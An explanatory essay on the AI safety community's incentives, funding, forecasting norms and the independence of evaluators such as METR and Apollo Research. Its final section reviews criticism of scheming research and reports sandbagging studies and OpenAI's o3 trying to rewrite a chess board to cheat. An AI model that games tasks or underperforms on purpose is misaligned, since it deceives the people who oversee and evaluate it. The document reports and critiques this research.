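# How the AI safety and forecasting community works: incentives, norms and the question of echo chambers

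## What the community is and why its incentives matter

The AI safety community is a network of researchers, forecasters, funders and forum writers who work on catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including human extinction. It has a few thousand members, many of them in Berkeley and San Francisco, with another cluster in London. They produce much of the research on how AI systems might escape human control, and many of the best-known forecasts of when AI systems will be able to do so.

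Most people who hear the community's claims about AI can't check them themselves. A legislator who hears that AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone has to decide how much to trust the speaker, and it helps to know what the speaker stands to gain or lose by saying so.

### Origins

The worry is older than the community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes back to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more capable. An organisation devoted to the problem came forty years later, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky went on to start LessWrong, a web forum about how to reason better, and the rationalist community grew up around it. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many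 prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, among them a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field. (Transformer is a news site about AI. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for a good deal of AI safety work.)

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, set out the worry in academic writing. His 2003 paper described a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses up everything within reach, including people, because its goal gives it no reason to stop. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider readership.

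Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, brought money and recruits. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) dates it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Early favourites included malaria nets and deworming pills. Many members later came to think preventing extinction does more good per dollar, since every future generation depends on it. A 2024 survey on the movement's forum found that members were about 69% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32.

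David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most machine learning academics wrote off concerns about AI safety as "very fringe". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with turning the philosophical concern into a technical agenda. The 2016 paper set out five problems that an engineer could work on, including reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the task.

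Forecasting developed alongside AI safety. Metaculus is a public website where people post probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcome is known. The EA Forum's *Metaculus* page, which collects posts about the site, lists cash contests, a project with the EA-linked charity evaluator GiveWell and a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with humans. The research group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about what they expect, and one of its surveys covered 2,778 authors.

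The people who built these institutions were mostly academics and technical staff, and their preferences have persisted. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an insider's complaint on the EA Forum, describes cultures that reward epistemic rigour, moral scrupulosity and "lone genius" contributions above building companies or coordinating people. Members who gain status through rigour have a reason to be accurate, at least where readers can tell rigour from the appearance of it.

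### Reach by late 2026

Forlini describes EA adherents gravitating to the leading AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many of them to work on safety. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first public share sale, on November 19, 2026, raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Some people whose field once depended on donations now work for one of the most valuable companies in the world.

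Some of the money also goes to elections. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network backs candidates who favour binding rules for AI developers. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that the network's Democrats won in the November midterms and its Republicans mostly lost. Democrats did well across the country that year, so it is hard to tell from these results what effect the money had.

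The community has less influence inside the US government than its critics sometimes suppose. Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, became head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The Trump administration has also targeted the movement. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September.

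The community also broadly agrees that the danger is serious but agrees on very little about what to do. The day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in the same field, led a public statement on the risks Anthropic was taking. The statement has drawn more than 1,000 signatures. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) makes a related charge against EA as a whole. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a disagreement among advocates over whether to press developers to stop or to help the ones they consider most responsible stay ahead. Claims about what "the AI safety community believes" therefore deserve some suspicion.

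### The community as an "epistemic community"

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton University, describes this network from the outside, and later critics have built on it. The paper uses two terms from the social sciences. An epistemic community is a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Its epistemic culture is the set of working habits by which members come to treat a hunch as knowledge, such as where they publish, whose criticism they seek and what evidence persuades them. Epistemic norms are the rules within that culture. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives the example that findings must be independently replicable.

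Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (EA), the long-term future and extinction risk have merged into a single AI safety epistemic community, and that the same activities recruit its members and produce its knowledge. In the abstract on the website of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, they list four areas where this happens: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

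The paper opens with an imagined computer science student, whose path shows how the parts of the community connect. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and decides to work on AI risk. 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, offers career advice and lists jobs. Forecasts make the work feel urgent, because a danger ten years away calls for different choices from one a century away. After joining an AI company, the student reads safety research that circulates on the forums, often without peer review, and may start to write some. Prizes attract other newcomers. A few years later, the next student sees the former student as one more informed person who takes the risk seriously, and counts that as evidence for the risk.

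That loop is real, but much of it exists in any healthy discipline. Oncology also recruits undergraduates, runs its own journals and gives its own prizes, and few people take that as a reason to doubt that cancer is real. The argument about weak error-checking is stronger. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed described people building on one another's forum posts very quickly, under a strong sense of urgency and without peer review. If an error enters such a system early, there may be nobody outside it whose job is to catch it.

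The project behind this evidence began in 2022, when researchers looked at who received grants from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which went bankrupt later that year. They also studied 80,000 Hours and the forums. Ahmed has since interviewed people in the field, and a companion study examined what alignment researchers do day to day. Recruits came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and they had read the same handful of books. Ahmed found most interviewees "very earnest". Not all of them identified with EA, and Ahmed had met people who wore the movement's merchandise but said they just liked the community.

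Work of this kind is good at showing how people enter a field and what keeps them there. It can't show what share of members believe in the danger because of their friends and what share because of an argument they checked. Starting from an EA funder's grantees also makes a study likely to find EA ties. The paper excludes parallel groups by design, including researchers who study present-day harms such as biased algorithms, so it offers no comparison that would show whether AI safety is unusually closed.

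Ahmed is also a critic of the field, and told Overthink that much of the recent alarm came out of "speculative fears". The paper appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of First Monday whose editors wanted to publish critical work that had struggled to find a publisher. The contributors reviewed one another's papers, the editors told Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Some earlier reviewers elsewhere had complained of negativity or of generalising about people, which the editors took as a sign of pressure against criticism. They may be right, but a small circle with shared commitments was reviewing its own work, which is close to what the paper describes in AI safety.

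### Forecasts, timelines and P(doom)

Much of what the community tells the public comes as a probability. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance isn't wrong if it doesn't happen, since that should occur three times in ten. The forecaster's reliability can only be judged over many forecasts. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they rate at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

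A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. People tend to quote the median, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance of this happening, but two people with a median of 2032 can disagree completely about whether it might happen next year. The stated level matters as much. Many timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has competing definitions. Ahmed reports that OpenAI's definition requires a system to outperform humans at every economically valuable task. Someone with a looser definition will give an earlier date without being any more optimistic about the technology.

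P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as community slang but has spread outside the community. Hendrix recalls Senator Chuck Schumer going round the room at one of the AI forums he hosted, trying to get everyone's figure. Those figures are hard to compare. If two people both think there is an 80% chance that someone builds superhuman AI this century, and a 25% chance of catastrophe if so, one might report the conditional number, 25%, while the other multiplies 0.8 × 0.25 and reports 20%, so they appear to disagree when they don't. People may also differ over what counts as "comparable" and over the deadline, so the gap between two answers may have little to do with AI.

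P(doom) estimates are also nearly impossible to score. If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to check them, and until then a believer can always say "not yet". A weather forecaster can check a forecast by the next morning, but almost the only feedback on a P(doom) estimate is how other people react to it. Incentives can therefore influence these estimates more than usual.

### What an incentive does and does not show

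An incentive to believe something changes how much a person's belief should count as evidence, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Judging a claim false because of its origins is known as the genetic fallacy. The opposite mistake is the appeal to popularity, which means accepting a claim just because many people believe it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. Write H for a claim and S for the event that a certain researcher endorses it. Then

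$$\frac{P(H \mid S)}{P(\neg H \mid S)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(S \mid H)}{P(S \mid \neg H)}$$

The last fraction measures how much more likely the endorsement is if the claim is true than if it is false, and it is the only part that incentives affect.

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true. If the researcher would endorse it 80% of the time were it true and 20% of the time were it false, the endorsement is four times as likely if the claim is true, and the reader should move to about 31%. Now suppose the researcher's salary and friendships depend on agreeing, so that the researcher would endorse the claim 60% of the time even if it were false. The endorsement is then only 1.33 times as likely if the claim is true, and the reader should move only to 13%. If the researcher would endorse the claim no matter what, the reader should stay at 10%, so learning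 about the incentive never pushes the reader below the starting point.

A statement against the speaker's own interest deserves extra weight, because the speaker would be unlikely to make it if it were false. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for talk of its downsides. If so, a reassuring paper from inside the company is weaker evidence than it looks, and a worrying one is stronger. But Transformer also argues that company leaders use warnings to present themselves as the responsible builders, which would make their worrying statements weaker evidence too. Readers therefore have to work out case by case which claims an incentive favors.

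The discount applies only to testimony. An experiment that a stranger can rerun counts the same no matter who ran it first. The Department of War's attack on EA therefore doesn't change the evidence on AI risk, and neither does the argument in *Whose Safety?* (2026) that the community has deep ties to eugenics, whatever either may show about the people involved. Likewise, Ahmed and colleagues take a critical stance and had friendly reviewers, which is a reason to put less weight on their agreement with their fellow contributors, but not a reason to think their description is mistaken.

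For any particular claim, then, a reader can ask, in this order:

1. Who is making it, and who funds, employs or lives with that person?
2. Has anyone outside the circle checked it, or do its many supporters all lean on one source?
3. What would the speaker have gained or lost by giving a more dramatic number, or a duller one?
4. If the number comes from a contest, did the rules make honesty the best strategy?
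5. What do superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in past tournaments, say about the same question, and how far are they from the specialists?
6. When somebody explains the belief away, is there evidence for the explanation, or only a label (and perhaps a prize for supplying one)?
7. What did the same people predict before, and what happened?
8. Do they hear the outsiders who disagree, and on what grounds do they dismiss them?

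## Mapping the people, places and money behind a claim

To judge how much weight an endorsement deserves, a reader needs to know who stands behind it, and the easiest way to find out is to draw a map. The reader can write the authors' names in the middle of a page and, around each name, add the author's employer, the employer's funders, the office where the author works and any earlier jobs in the field. The map should also include the reviewers and anyone who had the right to change the text or stop its publication. Much of this information is public, because many nonprofits list their donors and staff, and careful reports include a note on conflicts of interest.

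Then do the same for the people who endorse the report. Agreement between two people with different funders, offices and former employers counts for more than agreement between two people who share all of these. Suppose n people make equally reliable estimates, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (0 if their mistakes are unrelated, 1 if they always make the same mistake). Their average is then only as reliable as the average of

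$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

unrelated estimates. With ρ at 0.5, ten people count as 1.8 people, and a thousand people count as slightly fewer than two. The right value of ρ for the AI safety community is anyone's guess, and it will differ from question to question. But if it is anywhere near 0.5, the hundredth signature on an open letter adds almost nothing to the evidence for what the letter claims.

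### What each tie can show

Funders mainly influence which questions people work on, so knowing who funds a group is less help in predicting its conclusions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the dates and amounts of the larger gifts it receives. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $50 million in donations since 2022, about 96% of it from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. Yet Epoch's researchers have had a reputation in the community for expecting slower progress than most of their peers, which has annoyed some members. Coefficient Giving evidently funds people who disagree with one another. But it could also shrink Epoch drastically by declining to renew a grant, and that power may influence Epoch's reports even if Coefficient Giving never asks for a change.

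Epoch AI also does paid work for AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and keeps part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks. It says editorial independence is one of its tests for taking on a partner. These ties create different incentives. A donor worried about AI might like an alarming finding, a client might prefer a flattering one, and the stocks do best if investors stay excited.

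Previous jobs are harder to interpret. Someone who used to work at an AI company knows how the work is done there, but may still have friends or shares in the company, or resent it. You can't tell which from a CV. Shares are the easiest of these to ask about, and under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators count as independent only if they hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

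People who share an office are likely to hear each other's arguments early, in conversation over lunch, but sharing an office doesn't show that any of them were persuaded.

The right to edit or block a publication deserves the most attention, because whoever holds it can change what readers see. If a company's lawyers can remove a finding, readers won't know it existed unless the authors are allowed to say so. Ordinary reviewers have less power, but if they all come from the authors' own circle, the report has been tested less than readers might assume from the number of reviewers.

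### Where the community works

Berkeley has the oldest institutions. MIRI is there, along with the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at the University of California in 2016. Berkeley also has Constellation, a shared research centre where nonprofit researchers work alongside some AI company staff. OpenAI and Anthropic are 13 miles away in San Francisco. London has Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute. The work in Washington is mainly on policy, and Coefficient Giving was hiring there for its AI policy team in the summer of 2026.

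Universities play a smaller part than in most sciences, in large part because of money. Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff. American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research therefore turned to private donors, and the donors who already worried about AI were mostly effective altruists.

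Newcomers often enter through training programmes. The best known, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Its applications rose about 20-fold in three years, according to Transformer, and by late 2025 it was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Programmes like this also give newcomers a research topic and contacts, so a shared cohort or mentor belongs on the map. The same small group of donors funds many of these programmes.

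Total headcount is much less certain. The usual figure of a few thousand depends on who counts as a member. An engineer at OpenAI who builds filters against misuse works on safety, but may never have read LessWrong. The individual organisations are small, though. METR, an evaluator whose findings appear in most debates about AI risk, lists about 25 technical staff. Coefficient Giving has roughly 70 people working on AI safety grants. In a field of this size, the same people will inevitably appear as authors, reviewers and former colleagues, so these overlaps are weak evidence of anything improper.

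A close-knit community has advantages. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, Dovetail, told Transformer that hiring someone familiar is much easier, since a stranger is "literally a random person from the internet" who needs checking from scratch. A researcher who finds a flaw in a safety test can message the person who built it and get an answer the same day. People who think they have only a few years before superhuman AI will highly value the time saved.

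Personal references are a good way to find out whether somebody is honest and competent, but they are bad at catching an error that the referee and the applicant both make. If everyone in a building assumes that a certain kind of experiment is informative, a glowing reference from one of them won't reveal that it isn't.

### Who pays

Most of the money given away by Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Transformer put its spending on "navigating transformative AI" at more than $205 million between January 2024 and late 2025. That figure is now well out of date. Coefficient's public grant lists for 2025 alone add up to about $400 million, although this includes a second fund that covers catastrophic risks more broadly. Rough estimates for 2026 are about $1 billion.

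Other donors are growing faster than Coefficient Giving. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy givers, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and was on course for about $350 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to the field in 2025 and planned to give about $250 million in 2026. On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about three quarters of the main funders' money in 2025 and would supply a little over half in 2026. These shares are approximate because some grants pass through two funders and may be counted twice.

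The OpenAI Foundation's plans mean that wealth from AI companies is already changing who pays for safety work. The role of company staff is harder to see because Longview's total doesn't separate them from its other donors. Anthropic's first public share sale in November left many employees with very valuable stock, but staff usually have to wait some months after such a sale before they can sell their shares. If they become major donors, most of the effect should come in 2027 or later.

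That money would bring a new conflict of interest. A research group that depended on gifts of Anthropic stock would benefit when Anthropic did well, even if no one at the company ever spoke to it. METR refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, staff at leading AI companies. A group with such a rule gives up little money while most safety funding comes from elsewhere, but gives up more as company staff become a larger share of donors. Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether a group follows the rule when gifts arrive through a pooled fund.

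Concentrated funding can also narrow research. The usual example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers by studying its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers close to them. Language researchers also complained that trainees who ignored mainstream academic venues kept reinventing existing methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two researchers in the area, wrote in a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer that the field appeals to academics partly because students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

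It may still have been a good bet. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire, an interpretability company, to help monitor its training runs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI had by then also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. OpenAI presumably thinks the methods are useful. But even if this bet was good, relying on a single large funder is still a worry, because if it is wrong about something, there may be nobody with the money to pay for the alternative.

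Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the site's criticism of the funding network deserves a little extra weight, but only a little, because a funder can gain a reputation for openness by supporting its critics.

### A worked example: METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Lawmakers and journalists often treat it as the independent check on what AI companies say about themselves, so mapping the people, places and money behind its claims matters more than it does for most organizations.

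METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, is now at the US government's AI testing body. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and others from Coefficient Giving, Longview and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The people who evaluate AI companies, fund the evaluations and test models for the government have overlapping work histories.

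METR's published list of funders doesn't include Coefficient Giving, although a reader of those histories might expect it to. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced the grant together with funding for work at RAND, a policy research institute. PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*, a machine-written summary of that announcement, gives METR's share as about $17 million. Later donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. The list also includes Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, so METR has funders from the community as well as many from outside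 it.

METR also says it has never taken money from AI companies, but it does accept large amounts of free use of their models, which it needs for its tests. If a company withdrew this, it would harm METR less than losing its salary budget would, but METR's work would become slower and more expensive. Access to unreleased models matters even more, because METR cannot buy it elsewhere.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works out of Constellation, an office that also hosts some of those employees.

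The terms for who can change METR's reports shifted a good deal during 2026. The table compares four pieces of work: METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026); METR's June test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (2026); Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026); and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). "Raw reasoning" means the unedited notes a model writes as it works through a problem.

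| Published work | What METR could see | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Several companies' best internal models, with raw reasoning, and other private information | Each company approved which private information came out |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model and its raw reasoning, plus answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post |
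| Review of Anthropic's risk report, October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could redact or veto; it redacted nothing |
| Research speed at Anthropic, November | Extensive private data | Anthropic could redact private information; METR could disclose that it had |

Outside evaluators' access could also be very limited. In June, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by running it on 38 hard software tasks and reading a small amount of extra information from the company. The tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

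A bigger change came on October 15, when Anthropic announced that it would give a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with company equipment and desks. Anthropic kept the right to demand certain redactions but gave up any veto over METR's conclusions. In the November assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR reported the removal and added a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, though they can't check much of the reasoning.

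#### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges argues that it isn't. Under the legal standards for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic because of its staff's personal ties. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The last point seems to me the hardest to answer, because a bank can't deny access to its supervisors.

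Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that AI evaluators have settled rules to audit against, as the comparison with accountants assumes. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. If that is right, evaluators have to invent much of their method, and the people able to do so mostly trained in this community or at the companies. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the related problem of how to make the results of this access useful.

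Other critics have the opposite worry. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for being too close to effective altruism. That would tend to make them too alarmed about AI, whereas friendship with Anthropic's staff would tend to make them too lenient towards Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The first finding counts against a bias towards alarm, and the second against a bias towards Anthropic. The review shows that METR can publish findings Anthropic doesn't welcome, but one review can't rule out either bias, and a group pulled in both directions could still be wrong.

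Anthropic has also taken on evaluators with different ties. It names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consultancy with no roots in the AI safety community that sells services to large companies. Accenture's staff are less likely to share METR's assumptions, but they have more reason to keep a big corporate client happy.

### The assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms differ enough that a reader should look up each evaluator's separately.

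Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a six-week pilot with OpenAI starting in early December. It was unusually open about the conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, but covers computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and the final report will list what was refused. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

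Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its two reports, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its own limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal.

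METR plans to assess misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) and, separately, the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme, which OpenAI set up voluntarily, but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise.

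Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage employees with something awkward to report. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

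A restriction in Transluce's agreement may affect public knowledge more than any other. Transluce's staff will study at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but Transluce can publish results only about models OpenAI has released. The complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the public report from this pilot finds no problems, that would therefore be evidence only about the released models it covers.

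## How claims are made, checked and copied inside the community

A reader who knows who paid for a claim and who could edit it still knows little about whether anyone checked it for mistakes. The AI safety community has unusually explicit epistemic norms, and few academic fields have all of them. Members expect one another to put numbers on their beliefs, say how sure they are, announce when they change their minds, bet on disagreements and explain their reasoning.

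### What the norms catch

People often read different odds into the same phrase, and giving a number prevents this. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, asked colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. But a list of forecasts doesn't show whether someone's 30% is based on months of modelling or a gut feeling.

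Posts on LessWrong often open with an "epistemic status", a line in which the author might admit that the post is speculation written in an afternoon, so attentive readers know how much to discount it. People who cite the post tend to leave the warning out. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, give the example of a widely cited note by Apollo Research on whether AI models can recognise a test. Apollo warned at the start of the note that the analysis was less rigorous than its published papers, but later writers can still treat the result as firm.

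Members also admire people who announce that they have changed their minds, which makes it less embarrassing to drop a bad forecast. But someone who has drifted towards the group's view can get the same praise as someone who followed new evidence. Observers can partly check for this by looking at whether a forecaster's revisions are predictable. A forecaster who says 40% today should expect the figure to change, but not to rise on average. If next year's evidence has an even chance of raising it to 60%, it should have an even chance of lowering it to 20%. If observers can reliably predict the direction of the next revision, the forecaster is reacting too slowly to something already known.

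Overconfident people tend to lose money on bets. To bet, two people must also agree on what would settle the question, and sometimes they find that they never disagreed. Bets on catastrophe are awkward because the winner would not be alive to collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by paying Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. But doubling the money in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, so someone who just wanted a loan might have accepted the same terms.

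Publishing the reasoning behind a claim is probably the most useful of these habits, because it lets outsiders find the weak step. Summerfield and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, credit research on AI deception with high standards for releasing data and code. But this check depends on readers having time to do it. A forecast may come with a hundred pages of argument and a spreadsheet, and most people who repeat the headline figure won't have opened either. Readers who share the author's assumptions are also the least likely to notice them.

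### Votes and gatekeepers

On LessWrong, readers vote posts and comments up or down, and authors earn the points as "karma". Users with more karma have stronger votes. According to the table of weights by jimrandomh and other LessWrong contributors, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point from a new user and 2 from a user with 1,000 karma. Anyone can also cast a "strong vote", which is worth 1 point from a new user, 10 from a user with 25,000 karma and 16 from a user with 500,000.

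Giving more voting power to users with more karma protects the site from the crowd that arrives when a post goes viral elsewhere, but it does much less against a mistake that established users share. Karma comes from earlier votes, so people whose writing the community liked gain more say over what it reads next. Nobody automatically loses karma when a forecast fails five years later.

As a partial remedy, LessWrong lets readers vote separately on whether a comment is a good contribution and whether they agree with it. A well-argued case for an unpopular view can therefore score high on quality and low on agreement. When the site tried this out, one user predicted that the two scores would mostly move together and offered to bet on it, as is customary in the community.

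The LessWrong team also runs the Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical research that is much harder to join. Its 2021 guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, put membership at 50 to 100 people, who could post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. To join, applicants needed several existing members to be excited by their work; working on alignment for a living wasn't enough. The guide describes members' rating of one another's posts as a form of peer review.

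In practice, it helped to know people. A moderator explains in *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum* that the usual routes to membership were writing comments that members promoted, being known to the moderator for good alignment work, or attending certain events. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* describes a PhD student working on interpretability who applied twice in 2020 and heard nothing until a member contacted a moderator. Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit posts for review, which has made the process easier for outsiders.

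A selective forum keeps out a lot of confused writing, and its members can discuss technical work without explaining the basics each time. But members choose newcomers partly by whether they already like the newcomers' work, so someone who thinks the forum's whole approach is mistaken will find it harder to impress them than someone who improves on it.

### Publishing without peer review

As in the rest of machine learning, many of the community's papers appear first as preprints, which authors post online before any journal or conference has reviewed them. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. Reviewing is also poor, since it is unpaid and some overworked reviewers have handed it to ChatGPT.

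David Krueger, a Montreal professor, collected other, less flattering reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding academic venues. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others were that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers or were too busy.

Peer reviewers seldom rerun an experiment, so they miss most coding errors and nearly all fraud. They are better at noticing that a study has no control group or that its title overstates its results. Informal commenters can catch these faults too, but an author may ignore a comment, whereas a conference can reject the paper. Summerfield and colleagues looked at the main experimental papers then offered as evidence that AI systems scheme, and as far as they could tell none had passed formal peer review.

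### The comparison with talking apes

Scheming, in this literature, means that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Summerfield and his co-authors, all at the British government's AI Security Institute, think researchers studying it have repeated mistakes from earlier attempts to teach apes language.

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner took in a young chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs in a few years, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". Observers took this for a new phrase, although she may have named the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to go further with a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. But when Terrace recorded the sessions and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.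 Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a jumble of requests for an orange. After Terrace published these results in 1979, the funding disappeared.

The authors see the same reliance on striking anecdotes in the research on scheming, along with missing controls, vague theory and language that attributes human motives to software. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. That result fits the dull explanation that models follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, the researchers' definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might just be bad ones. (The authors accept the main finding about OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.)

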